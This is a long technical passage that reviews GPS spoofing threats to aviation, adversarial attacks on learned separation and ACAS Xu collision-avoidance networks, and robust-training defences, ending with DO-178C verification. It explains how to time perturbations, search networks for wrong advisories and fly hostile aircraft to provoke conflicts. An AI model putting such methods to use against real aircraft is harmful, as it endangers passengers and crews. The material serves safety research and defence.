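Interference with satellite navigation has become routine for airlines. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 28.1 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 in 2025. The rate has levelled off, but false signals make up a growing share of reported incidents. According to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026), reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing rose by 193%. Reports of spoofing may have risen partly because crews have learned to recognise it. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) quotes a researcher who tracks the problem and estimates that it affects about 900 flights a day.

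The position reported in the cockpit moves, sometimes by miles, and the clock may jump too. Boeing (2026) also lists abnormal differences between ground speed and airspeed, and the loss of ADS-B, the system through which airliners broadcast their positions. Traffic data can therefore be missing as well as wrong, and a nearby aircraft that stops broadcasting may drop out of a network's input. Zongo and colleagues do not model lost broadcasts.

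These figures show that false signals reach civil aircraft every day, but not that anyone has misled a separation system with a small, well-chosen error. Most of the interference is aimed at military drones and missiles, and software can easily reject a jump of several miles. The studies below assume errors small enough to look plausible. The president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt that controllers would space aircraft farther apart after interference. A network would have to learn this response or receive it from outside.

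### From a false distance to a wrong action

Under a toy policy, a drone following another on the same route computes 2 − 0.01·d, where d is the reported distance between them in metres. It slows down if the result is positive and otherwise holds its speed. At 180 m, the result is 0.2 and the drone slows. A false extra 30 m raises d to 210, so the result is −0.1 and the drone holds its speed.

The policy switches at 200 m, so at a true distance of 180 m, an error of 20 m would have been enough to keep the drone from slowing. That margin is the result divided by the slope, 0.2 / 0.01. An attacker who can add at most 30 m to the measured distance can prevent the drone from slowing only when the true distance is between 170 and 200 m. At 150 m the result is 0.5, and adding 30 m lowers it only to 0.2, so the drone still slows. Real networks have many inputs and irregular boundaries between actions,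 but there too a small perturbation can change the action only near a boundary.

Whether the error leads to an accident depends on its size and duration. If the drone closes in at 10 m/s and slows by 2.57 m/s every second, as in the simulation by Zongo and colleagues, the gap shrinks by about another 15 m before the closing stops. With correct data, the drones get no nearer than about 185 m. Overstating the distance by 30 m at every step reduces this to 155 m, which is still safe. Overstating it by 120 m at every step delays the first slowing until the true distance is 80 m, so the NMAC happens before the drone reacts. A single false reading reduces the minimum distance by about 10 m.

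The drone could guard against the 30 m error by assuming that every neighbour is 30 m closer than reported, which is the idea behind some in-flight filters. It would then slow down for drones as far as 230 m away.

### Choosing the moment to attack

If only some moments are near a boundary, an attacker gains little by corrupting the others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, with what they describe as the first attack on a learned air traffic controller. The network flies one aircraft across a two-dimensional airspace to a target. Between 3 and 25 other aircraft fly fixed routes at constant speed and do not react to it. The network takes in 20 numbers, of which 12 give the positions and velocities of the three nearest aircraft and eight describe its own aircraft and the target. It can speed up, slow down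 or hold speed while turning left, turning right or going straight, which gives nine possible actions.

The design splits the decision between two networks. For each action, one estimates future penalties for collisions and conflicts, and the other estimates how soon the aircraft will reach its target. The software adds the two scores and picks the action with the best total among those whose safety score passes a threshold. Without an attack, 2.0% of flights ended in a collision in 500 scenarios with ten routes, compared with 15.0% for a conventional single network that took in all the traffic. However, the aircraft took an average of 316 steps to reach its target with two networks, compared with 203 with one.

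Wang and colleagues then applied the one-step gradient-sign formula to the inputs, with ε at 0.03, to attack either the safety scores or the target scores. Attacks on the safety scores caused collisions without much delay. Attacks on the target scores caused long detours, which also led to collisions because an aircraft that stays longer in busy airspace meets more traffic.

The attacker decides when to act by measuring how much higher the network scores its best action than its worst. The attacker converts the nine scores into shares that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the score, and subtracts the smallest share from the largest. If all nine actions score the same, the difference is zero and there is no point in attacking. If eight actions score 0 and one leads to a collision, scoring −1, the difference is 0.08. If one action scores 0 and the other eight lead to collisions,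 each scoring −1, it is 0.16. The attacker corrupts the inputs only when the difference exceeds a threshold, because a wrong choice would then have serious consequences.

Corrupting 25% of the steps in this way caused as many collisions as corrupting all of them. Corrupting 10% was enough to match the full attack's effect on conflicts, flight time and failures to arrive. Random timing was much less efficient, and the attacker had to corrupt about half the steps before the average flight became noticeably longer. This fits the drone simulation by Zongo and colleagues, which had a very different set-up and where corrupting a quarter of the observations at random did almost no harm.

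Wang and colleagues argue that fewer corrupted steps also make the attack harder to detect. This is true of a detector that averages over the flight, because three quarters of the data it examines is genuine. A detector that compares each position with the previous one might do better against a timed attack than against a constant one. If a drone cruising at 20 m/s reports a position 60 m too far forward for one second, it appears to have flown at 80 m/s, more than twice its top speed. A drag-off attack produces no such jump. An attacker also may not be able to switch the error on and off cleanly. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* mentions a warning to pilots that the effects of spoofing can persist.

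The timed attack made a large difference only to the safest of the four networks compared. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy of that network's scores, which the attacker uses to find the dangerous moments. They conclude that designers should let users see why a network acts as it does but keep its internal structure hidden. Secrecy would make the attack harder to prepare, but it would not make the network less sensitive to a bad input at a dangerous moment.

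The attack is also more powerful than satellite spoofing would allow, because it changes all 20 inputs independently, including the target's coordinates, which the aircraft already knows. Wang and colleagues do not convert the budget of 0.03 into metres or state how close two aircraft must come to count as a collision. The timing result is therefore more useful than the collision rates.

### Searching the ACAS Xu networks for wrong advisories

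The ACAS Xu networks score five advisories and choose the one with the lowest score: clear of conflict (no turn), a weak turn of 1.5° a second to the left or right, and a strong turn of 3° a second to the left or right. Designers made 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has only five inputs, so it is small enough to search for adversarial inputs with exact methods instead of gradient steps.

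Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *ReLUSyn*, wrote the attack as an optimisation problem. A ReLU unit either passes its sum on or outputs zero, so one yes-or-no variable per unit turns the network into linear equations. A commercial solver looks for the smallest change to the inputs that gives a chosen wrong advisory the lowest score. If the solver shows that the equations have no solution, no such attack exists within the limits, but if it runs out of time, an attack may still exist.

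The table gives the results when the attacker wanted one particular wrong advisory to win and did not care how the others ranked.

| Inputs the attacker could change | Searches | Attacks found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 100 s |
| 2 | 40 | 9 | 549 s |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 1,452 s |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 5,030 s |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 7,229 s |

In total, 33 of the 140 searches succeeded (the paper's text gives 32). The drop in the last row probably occurred because the larger searches ran out of time, which Kashyap and colleagues report as a frequent problem, so the true number of attacks is likely to be higher. The drop does not show that the network resists attacks on all five inputs, because a solver allowed to change five inputs can still change only four.

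Two of 16 searches succeeded when the attacker also specified which advisory should come second, and none did when the attacker specified the complete ranking. An attacker might care about the ranking because an odd one, such as a strong left turn first and a weak right turn second, could reveal the attack.

The searches were too slow to run during an encounter. Even the quickest averaged 100 seconds on an eight-core server, so an attacker would have to prepare the perturbations in advance for encounters that might never happen exactly as planned. HCAS, a smaller collision-avoidance network, was easier to mislead, with 20 of 28 searches succeeding and average times under a minute. All of these attacks require the network's weights, which Kashyap and colleagues concede would be hard to obtain for a system in service.

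The size of the changes is also hard to judge, because the limit was 5 for each input, with no unit. The published ACAS Xu networks take distance in feet and angles in radians, and while 5 feet is a trivial error, 5 radians is most of a full circle. The success rates are therefore little help in estimating how wrong a real sensor would have to be to mislead the network.

In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) distinguished more carefully between mistaken and sensible changes in the advisory. They took about 2.66 million encounters with known correct advisories and grouped similar ones until each group had a single correct advisory. This gave 7,100 groups with more than one encounter. The advisory should be the same throughout a dense group, so any point where the network gives a different one is probably a mistake. For one of the 45 networks, they searched the 40 densest groups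 with Reluplex, a proof tool that either finds such a point or proves that none exists.

Reluplex proved 18 groups free of wrong advisories and found wrong advisories in 6. In 9 more it ruled out some wrong advisories but ran out of time on the rest, and in 3 it reached no result within the 12-hour limit. (These add up to 36, and the paper does not account for the other four.) The networks' developers then suggested a stricter test, in which the relative heading and both speeds had to match those of nearby encounters with correct advisories, so that only distance and direction could vary. Wrong advisories remained in 4 of the 6 groups. Some were the opposite of the right answer, such as a strong left turn instead of a strong right.

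Experts on the system confirmed that these were real errors but considered them border cases, confined to small ranges and not crucial, and called the system fairly robust. The search gives only limited support for that view, because it covered only the 40 densest groups in one network. The proofs cover even less, because Reluplex could not handle straight-line distance and Gopinath and colleagues had it add up the differences in the five inputs instead. The region it checks is therefore a diamond inside the sphere around the group's centre, and in five dimensions the diamond fills only about 5% of the sphere.

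### When a changed advisory matters

An opposite turn can be harmless in a border case, where two advisories have almost the same score, often because either would work. For example, if an intruder is coming straight at the aircraft and holds its course, turning left is as good as turning right.

An advisory that is harmless against an intruder on a fixed course can be dangerous against one with its own collision-avoidance system, unless the two systems coordinate their turns. In a head-on encounter, the aircraft move apart if both turn right, but if one turns left and the other right, they move to the same side and stay in each other's way. Neither ACAS Xu search simulated the rest of the encounter after a wrong advisory, so the results don't show which of these advisories would have ended in a collision.

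How long a wrong advisory lasts matters as much as its direction, as it did for the toy drone. At 100 m/s, a strong turn moves an aircraft about 256 m sideways in ten seconds, and a weak turn about 130 m. An aircraft that turns strongly left instead of right for ten seconds therefore ends up about 510 m from where it should be. After one second the difference is only 5 m, and the aircraft can still reverse the turn. An attacker therefore has to keep the advisory wrong while the distance and direction change, or attack too late for the aircraft to correct its course.

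A single false alarm is less dangerous, but an unnecessary turn or change of speed can still bring an aircraft into conflict with a third aircraft. Repeated false alarms may also lead pilots to ignore the system. Crews already experience this when spoofed positions set off terrain warnings at safe altitudes. According to the FAA guidance that Hunt quotes, trust in flight-deck systems is hard to regain.

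### Provoking a bad response

An attacker can also fly an aircraft in a way that the network handles badly, without altering any data. The network's inputs are then all correct, so checks on them will find nothing wrong.

Guo, Brittain and Wei used this idea as a test in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*. They applied adaptive stress testing, the failure search that Julian and colleagues used on the taxiing network, but instead of disturbing images, they trained some of the aircraft to cause conflicts. In each simulated episode, 30 airliners fly along two routes that cross. Most follow a learned separation network that controls only their speed. The hostile aircraft can only speed up, slow down or hold speed, and are rewarded for getting close to others, with the full reward for coming within 3 nautical miles. The researchers measured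 the average number of aircraft per episode that have a conflict, meaning a loss of separation, which is far milder than the NMACs in the drone studies.

With one hostile aircraft, an average of 2.02 aircraft per episode had a conflict, compared with 1.20 when that aircraft chose its speed changes at random. Nearly all of the increase came from conflicts between the hostile aircraft and a protected one. A hostile aircraft leaves the simulation after its first conflict, and a conflict normally involves two aircraft, so the hostile aircraft must have come into conflict with a protected one in roughly nine episodes out of ten.

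With two hostile aircraft, 3.89 aircraft had conflicts after training, compared with 2.12 with random actions. Conflicts between protected aircraft also rose, from 0.21 to 0.34 aircraft per episode. Guo and colleagues infer that hostile aircraft can push protected ones into each other. The evidence is mixed, though, because with five hostile aircraft, conflicts between protected aircraft fell from 0.27 to 0.17. Training also made little difference to the overall number of aircraft that had conflicts in that case, which was 5.30 after training and 5.20 with random actions.

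The tests have no episodes in which all the aircraft behave normally under the same conditions, so the number of conflicts that would have occurred anyway is unknown. Not every conflict can be blamed on the network, because the aircraft cannot leave their routes, and one that can only change speed has few ways to escape another that is flown to get close to it. Measuring how much of the failure is due to the network would require comparing its performance with the best possible use of the same speed controls.

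Ordinary faults caused as much trouble as hostile aircraft. In one set of tests, some aircraft lost the ability to receive traffic data and kept a constant speed. With ten such aircraft and one hostile aircraft, an average of 8.09 aircraft per episode had a conflict, 5.48 of them in conflicts between a protected aircraft and one that had lost its data. Replacing the trained hostile aircraft with a random one reduced the total only to 7.28.

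Guo and colleagues also searched for failures without hostile aircraft, by changing the speed limits for all aircraft. The simulator's usual range was 156 to 346 knots. When the search could raise the minimum to as much as 280 knots, the worst setting it found gave 1.60 aircraft with conflicts per episode. When it could also lower the maximum to as little as 300 knots, the worst setting gave 5.40. These are the worst results of a search, so they are not directly comparable with the averages for hostile aircraft. The conflicts probably occurred because narrower limits leave the network less room to separate aircraft by speed alone. An air traffic authority could impose such limits because of noise or weather, and a network trained under the old limits would then be operating in conditions outside its training.

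## Training networks to withstand perturbed inputs

A network is least reliable in conditions that its training left out, so one remedy is to train it on false positions and altered pixels. Developers can add random errors to the training data, or they can use adversarial training, which searches at every training step for the most harmful error within a set limit and trains the network on it.

### Training on the worst input found

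Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the loss L small on average over the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed each example:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the input, y the right answer and δ the perturbation. Each training step begins with the inner maximum, where the software holds the weights fixed and searches for the δ within the budget that raises the loss most, usually with the one-step formula or PGD. It then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at x + δ. The next step needs a new search because changing the weights changes which δ raises the loss most.

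These searches slow training. An ordinary training step needs one gradient calculation. A one-step attack adds another, which roughly doubles the training time, and PGD with ten steps adds ten, so training takes about eleven times as long. Neither search is certain to find the worst δ, so the network learns to withstand the perturbations that the search finds, which may be milder.

A false input can hide information that the network needs, so a better search would not solve every problem. The toy drone in the previous section slows down when a neighbour is less than 200 m away. If the measured distance can be wrong by 30 m, a reported 190 m could mean 160 m, where the drone should slow, or 220 m, where it need not. The network receives the same number in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The penalties used in training determine which answer it learns. If the penalty for a missed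 slowdown is much larger than the penalty for a needless one, the drone learns the 30 m safety margin described earlier and will sometimes slow for a neighbour that is really 260 m away.

### A separation network trained on false positions

In reinforcement learning there is no correct answer y for each input, and the harm from a wrong action may appear only many seconds later. In a March 2026 study of delivery drones, Zongo and colleagues therefore attack a value function V instead of a loss. V(S) is a learned estimate of the total future reward from the traffic state S, with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. All the rewards in this study are penalties. Each neighbour within 500 m adds a penalty every second, which grows from zero at 500 m to 0.08 at just over 100 m. Inside 100 m, which counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the penalty rises by a further 1. States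 with close neighbours therefore have low values.

Each second, the network receives the true state with probability 1 − R. With probability R it receives a false state Ξ instead, in which each number can differ from the true one by at most its κ. The reward always depends on the true positions, since a collision is a physical event whatever the network received. If S is the next true state and r the reward for reaching it, the quantity that the adversary tries to reduce is

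r + γ · [(1 − R) · V(S) + R · V(Ξ)]

Only the last term depends on the adversary's choice, so the adversary wants the Ξ with the lowest V. An exact search would be impractical during training. Zongo and colleagues therefore treat V as linear around S, which leads to their version of the one-step formula, with ∇V(S) for the gradient of V at S:

Ξ = S − κ · sign(∇V(S))

This lowers the estimated value by κ times the size of the slope, summed over all inputs. It needs one gradient calculation per observation, without an inner loop or a second network trained as an adversary.

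The paper proves that the approximation misses the true minimum by at most L/2 times the sum of the squared κ values, where L measures how quickly the slopes of V can change. A full table has 12 position coordinates, which at 60 m each alone add 43,200 m² to the sum, so this bound is useful only if the slopes barely change across the region. The proof also assumes that the slopes change smoothly, but the network uses leaky ReLU units, which scale down negative inputs, so their slope jumps at zero.

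Training has two phases. In the first, a policy (the rule, here a network, that turns observations into actions) learns from true observations with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. Zongo and colleagues then freeze this policy and its value function and use them as a teacher. In the second phase, a new policy learns from partly corrupted observations, with R ranging from 0 to 0.5, while the adversary uses the slopes of the teacher's value function to compute its attack. Freezing the value function keeps the attack consistent, because an adversary that used the new policy's own value function and the new policy would keep adjusting to each other.

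The new policy also trains with two extra penalties, which act as regularisers, terms that discourage unwanted solutions:

loss = PPO loss + 0.01 · D(response to S, response to Ξ) + 0.01 · D(teacher's response to S, response to S)

A response is the set of probabilities that the policy assigns to slowing down, holding speed and speeding up. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The invariance penalty compares the responses to S and Ξ, which discourages the policy from changing its decision because of a false input. The anchoring penalty keeps the policy close to the teacher when the input is true.

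Zongo and colleagues also trained policies with one of the penalties removed. The policy trained without anchoring had many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) even when every observation was true. Without anchoring, a network can fully satisfy the invariance penalty by giving the same response to every input. The policy trained without the invariance penalty did well at low levels of corruption but deteriorated sharply once R passed about 0.5.

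The test airspace has two routes of about 10 km that cross once and later merge. Drones enter each route at least 30 seconds apart, which is 600 m at cruising speed, so most of the conflicts presumably arise where the routes meet. Averaged over 100 episodes, the robust policy kept NMACs near zero up to an R of about 0.35, compared with about 0.25 for the ordinary one. At an R of 0.95, the robust policy had about 5 NMACs per episode, compared with 18 for the ordinary one.

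The robust policy was as safe as the ordinary one when all the observations were true. The study reports only NMACs and minimum distances, so it is unknown whether the robust policy was as fast. Flight times would show any needless slowdowns like those of the toy drone. The larger improvement, from 18 NMACs to 5, came at a level of corruption where neither policy is fit for use. At the levels where the policies are safe, training raised the tolerable share of false observations from about a quarter to about a third.

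### Whether the simulated adversary is the right one

V(Ξ) is the value that the drone could expect if the false picture were true, but the harm depends on the action that the picture causes the drone to take in the real traffic. In some situations, a false picture with a lower V(Ξ) does less harm. Values are low when neighbours are close, so an adversary that minimises V(Ξ) will tend to make neighbours appear closer than they are. If the toy drone's neighbour is 180 m away and the adversary reports 120 m, the drone slows down, which is the correct action. Reporting 240 m would keep it from slowing, but this adversary would not choose that report because it would raise V(Ξ).

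False alarms can cause near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Two drones due to reach a crossing at the same time can avoid each other if one slows and the other keeps its speed. If both slow equally because each appears too close to the other, they still arrive together. This may explain some of the ordinary policy's 18 NMACs. But training on false alarms does not necessarily prepare a policy for an attacker who hides a real danger.

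*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (July 2026), by two of the same researchers, uses an adversary that does hide danger, making distances look larger and approaching drones appear to move apart. With the adversary at full strength, the ordinary policy had only 0.67 NMACs per episode. Unlike the earlier error model, this adversary also leaves headings correct and mixes the same proportion of error into every observation instead of replacing some observations at random. Because of these differences, the result does not show that hidden danger is less harmful than false alarms. A filter that corrects the observations in flight cut the ordinary policy's NMACs by 90% on average, but the study did not test the robust policy, with or without the filter.

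The frozen teacher raises a similar doubt, because the attack exploits the teacher's weak points, and a policy trained to cover those may have others. Zongo and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attack for the robust policy before testing it. If they reused the teacher's value function, the robust policy faced only the kind of attack it had trained against. They also compared the robust policy only with the ordinary policy and with reduced versions of itself, so the results do not show whether their method is better than other robust training methods.

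The adversary's timing is also unrealistic. It corrupts each second's observation independently, so at an R of 0.35 a run of false observations lasts 1.5 seconds on average. The chance that ten given consecutive observations are all false is 0.35 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 36,000. A drone that spends 500 seconds on its route would have such a run on roughly one flight in a hundred. But a drone could easily get false positions for ten seconds if it flew beside a tall building or if a spoofer captured its receiver. The robust policy's near-zero NMACs at 0.35 are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a drag-off attack.

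### The bound on long-run losses

Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on how much corrupted observations can cost. Suppose the KL divergence between the policy's responses to the true and false states is at most B on average, and no action in any state has a value larger in size than Qmax. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts B into a limit on how far the probabilities of the three actions can shift. It follows that a single decision based on the false state loses at most Qmax · √(2B) on average. Adding up the losses from all future decisions, each discounted by γ and corrupted with probability R, gives

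expected loss ≤ γR / (1 − γ) · Qmax · √(2B)

The paper does not report γ or the B that training achieved. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, and R is 0.35, the first factor is 34.65. If B is, for illustration, 0.02, then √(2B) is 0.2 and the limit is about 6.9 · Qmax. A B of 0.02 is roughly the divergence of a policy that gives slowing down a probability of 80% on the true state and 71% on the false one.

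This limit is too loose to be informative, because it is seven times the largest possible loss. Every reward in the study is zero or negative, so every value lies between −Qmax and 0, and no two values can differ by more than Qmax. At the same γ and R, B would have to be below about 0.0004 for the limit to be less than Qmax.

Even a tight limit would not guarantee safety. Training reduces B for the one false state that the formula computes, but other false states within κ may change the decision more. B is also an average, so it could stay low even if the policy responded very differently in a few rare and dangerous states. The loss of value also does not determine the number of NMACs, because the penalty for 25 seconds with a neighbour 300 m away equals the extra penalty for one second inside 100 m.

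### Adversarial training on runway images

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) was an early attempt to apply adversarial training to landing. It adapted a large image network that had learned to find lane markings in 35,000 road pictures, since lane markings resemble the lines of a runway. It kept the network's 307 million weights frozen and trained about 7 million extra parameters on runway pictures from the first version of LARD. Five clients each trained on 2,800 pictures and sent only the resulting parameters to a central server. This arrangement, called federated learning, lets airlines or manufacturers train a shared network without sharing their pictures.

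The clients paired every picture with an attacked copy. The loss penalised differences between the network's internal features for the two versions, much as the invariance penalty does for differences in the drones' decisions. The researchers then measured the average error over six quantities: the distance along the approach, two angles giving the aircraft's position relative to the intended path, and its yaw, pitch and roll.

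| Test pictures | Error without an attack | Error under attack | Error under attack without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,221 synthetic | 19.5% | 21.4% | 43.9% |
| 103 real | 26.3% | 29.0% | 48.5% |

Adversarial training roughly halved the error on attacked synthetic pictures, and attacks then added only two or three percentage points to the error on synthetic or real pictures. But the network was inaccurate even without an attack. Its average error on unattacked real pictures was 26.3%, while the simulated landing controller that Shoouri and colleagues tested could tolerate distance errors of up to 15%. The comparison is rough because the average combines distance with angles, and a tiny error in an angle close to zero can be a huge percentage.

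The resistance to attack is also hard to generalise. The researchers made the attacked pictures with seven algorithms, including the one-step formula and PGD, and used the same algorithms in training and testing. They do not state ε, so the size of the changes is unknown. The results show that a network can learn to resist familiar attacks, but they are not evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones, or of what happens when its estimates steer an aircraft.

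Part of the improvement may come from something other than adversarial training. The same design had an error of 34.8% on attacked synthetic pictures with adversarial training alone, compared with 21.4% when it also used federated learning. The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of features that the five clients learn. The paper does not settle whether the version without federated learning did worse because it trained on fewer pictures.

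### Training against wrong actions

A false position does harm by causing a wrong action, so a policy that leaves room for wrong actions might also withstand false positions. This is the idea behind action-robust training, which Panda and Guo (2024), in *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing*, applied to drones. The drone's network and an adversary network play a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. During training, the drone carries out a mixture of their choices:

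action = (1 − α) · (the drone's choice) + α · (the adversary's choice)

There may be no single pair of networks at which neither side could do better by changing its network. The goal of training is therefore a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses among a range of networks with set probabilities. In simulated spoofing attacks designed to cause conflicts, the resulting policy had fewer conflicts and more conflict-free paths than other learned policies.

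The method spares the developer from having to predict which sensor will be wrong. But α limits how wrong the action can be in training, and a large enough position error could reverse the drone's choice. A larger α prepares the policy for worse actions but makes training less stable. A year later, in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (2025), the same researchers found that the best α depends on the strength of the attack. They trained four policies, with α from 0.1 to 0.4. The policy with α at 0.3 usually had the most stable value estimates under attack, but at one attack strength the policy with α at 0.2 did better.

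They switched between the four policies and an ordinary one. The selection algorithm tracks how much attacks change each policy's value estimates, gives recent results more weight, and usually picks a policy whose estimates have changed little. Measuring the change requires both the true and the false observation, so it can be done in a simulator but not on a drone under attack.

Panda and Guo tested the switching system with one drone flying past four moving obstacles while a 50-step PGD attack corrupted the drone's observations. The system produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than ordinary adversarial training and slightly fewer conflicts on average, though the number of conflicts varied more between flights. Its clearer benefit was efficiency, since the adversarially trained policy took longer paths to avoid conflicts.

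The attack sizes are hard to relate to real spoofing. The drone's protected zone has a radius of 1.5 units. If the PGD budget is in the same units, the strongest attack moved each coordinate by up to 2.5, more than the radius. A separate spoofing test shifted the reported position by only 0.04 to 0.06 at each step, about a thirtieth of the radius. Neither test resembles a moderate error that grows over time.

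The paper claims to prove that the switching system is "antifragile", meaning that it improves when disturbed. The proof concludes that the expected reward never stops increasing under attack, but it differentiates both sides of an inequality, which is invalid because one quantity can stay above another while falling faster. The algorithm can only choose among existing policies, so against a steady attack its performance levels off at that of the best one. It can recover from a poor initial choice, which is useful but a weaker property than antifragility.

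Robustness to one attack may not carry over to another. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It tested several drone policies against a fixed spoofing attack that none had encountered in training. The best of the existing robust methods completed only 20 to 24% of its missions, fewer than the ordinary policy with no robust training.

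Their own method starts with an action-robust policy and exposes it to gradually stronger gradient attacks. Each stage is designed to keep the errors in the policy's value estimates similar to those of the stage before, so that the policy doesn't lose what it has learned. The adapted policy completed 99 to 100% of its missions under the fixed spoofing attack. Under a different attack, which lured the drone toward obstacles, its median mission was up to 22% shorter than with the best other robust method.

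Panda and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an unfamiliar attack can reduce performance. The limit depends on how closely the value errors under that attack resemble those at the end of training, which nobody can measure before knowing the attack. The 99% figure is a good result against one unfamiliar attack, but the failure of the earlier robust methods shows that it would be risky to expect the same result against another.

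### Training with random errors

Adding random noise to the inputs takes much less computation than searching for the worst perturbation, because it needs no extra gradient calculations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trained two networks to control the speed and heading of drones, one with random errors in the observed positions and one without. In tests with position errors, the two networks had similar numbers of losses of separation. Both did better than Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a conventional method that steers to increase the distance at the closest point of approach.

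MVP is a reasonable baseline. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) reports that it handles position noise better than Velocity Obstacle, another conventional method. The study's results may also explain why the noise training made so little difference. When a conflict is only just within a detector's look-ahead time, a single noisy check has less than a 50% chance of detecting it, but the detector repeats the check as the aircraft approach each other. A network that keeps choosing new actions also gets repeated chances, so it may handle independent errors well enough without special training. Repeated chances would not help as much against persistent errors, such as those from reflections and spoofing.

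Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, found a much larger benefit from training with a wider range of faults. They trained networks for a ground-based service that resolves conflicts between drones, air taxis and other aircraft. The training included position noise, lost communications, defective sensors and some uncooperative traffic. The most resilient network had a third as many critical safety violations as one trained in ideal conditions.

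This is consistent with the result of Vlaskin and colleagues, because noise leaves the network with an approximate position for every aircraft, while a lost message leaves it with an outdated position for an aircraft, or none at all. There is no reason to expect a network trained without missing data to handle it well. The improvement had limits, as the network was somewhat less reliable when none of the other aircraft cooperated and their intentions changed during the encounter. Fremond and colleagues concluded that mixing drones with crewed aircraft would remain hazardous when a ground-based service has only a short look-ahead time.

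### Why training gives no guarantee

On this evidence, this training is worthwhile when developers can predict the kind of error and reproduce it in a simulator. The finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. The drone results suggest that the training need not reduce safety when the inputs are correct, although its effect on delays is largely unmeasured.

Training on perturbed inputs cannot guarantee safety, because it adjusts the network's weights using only the inputs it tries. In the drone study by Zongo and colleagues, a full traffic table contains 24 numbers that the adversary can falsify, covering positions, speeds and headings. Setting each number to its highest or lowest permitted value gives about 16.8 million falsified tables for a single traffic situation, and a dangerous one may lie between those extremes. The training run had 2 million steps, and the attack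 formula produced one falsified table for each situation it corrupted. A policy can perform well on all of those tables and still fail on a similar one. Ruling that out would require a proof that covers every falsified table within the permitted limits.

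## Why tests for conventional avionics software prove little about a network

Developers test conventional avionics software but rarely prove that it works correctly for every input. Regulators accept the tests because the developers can also show what each part of the code is for. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable way to comply with the regulations, but not the only one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017) and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety. Developers of a neural network may therefore offer other evidence, but it must be as convincing as the evidence for conventional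 software.

### How developers verify conventional software

A separate safety assessment gives each piece of software a level, from A, where a fault could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where a fault would not affect safety. Software at a higher level must meet more objectives. Developers derive high-level software requirements from the requirements for the whole system, then refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. At each step, they check that the more detailed version still satisfies the previous one.

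Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, followed this process for Level B software that steers a drone away from other aircraft. They wrote the requirements in a formal language and used a tool to search for contradictions. The tool found a case in which the software identified a threat but ordered no manoeuvre. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should start, and another did not specify which of several threats took priority. After the team rewrote both, the tool found no further cases.

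Such checks are evidence that the requirements are clear and consistent, but not that they are the right ones. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C and found that the standard treats correct software as safe software. This is justified only if the system requirements include everything needed for safety, and DO-178C leaves checking that to the separate safety assessment.

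Developers also keep traceability records, which link each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), these links show that the code addresses every requirement and that every line has a purpose.

Tests come from the requirements too, as a clarification from EUROCAE confirms for Levels A to D. A tester who worked from the code would tend to accept whatever it does as correct. Testers divide the possible values of an input into equivalence classes, so that testing one value in a class counts as testing all of them, and they add values at the boundaries (Cantone, 2020, *Equivalence Class Testing*). For the toy drone described earlier, which slows down when a neighbour is less than 200 m away, normal tests might use 100, 199, 200 and 400 m. Robustness tests use invalid values,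 such as −5 m. Passing the normal tests is evidence that the software meets its requirements, and passing the robustness tests is evidence that bad data will not make it malfunction.

Finally, developers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines the main measures. Suppose the drone must slow down if its neighbour is closer than 200 m or the neighbour's reported position is out of date. The whole rule is a decision, and its two parts are conditions.

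| Coverage | What the tests must achieve | Tests that suffice for the drone's rule | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Every statement runs | Near neighbour, current position | A, B, C |
| Decision | Every decision comes out both true and false | The test above, plus a far neighbour with a current position | A, B |
| Modified condition/decision (MC/DC) | Every condition changes its decision's outcome on its own | Both tests above, plus a far neighbour with an outdated position | A |

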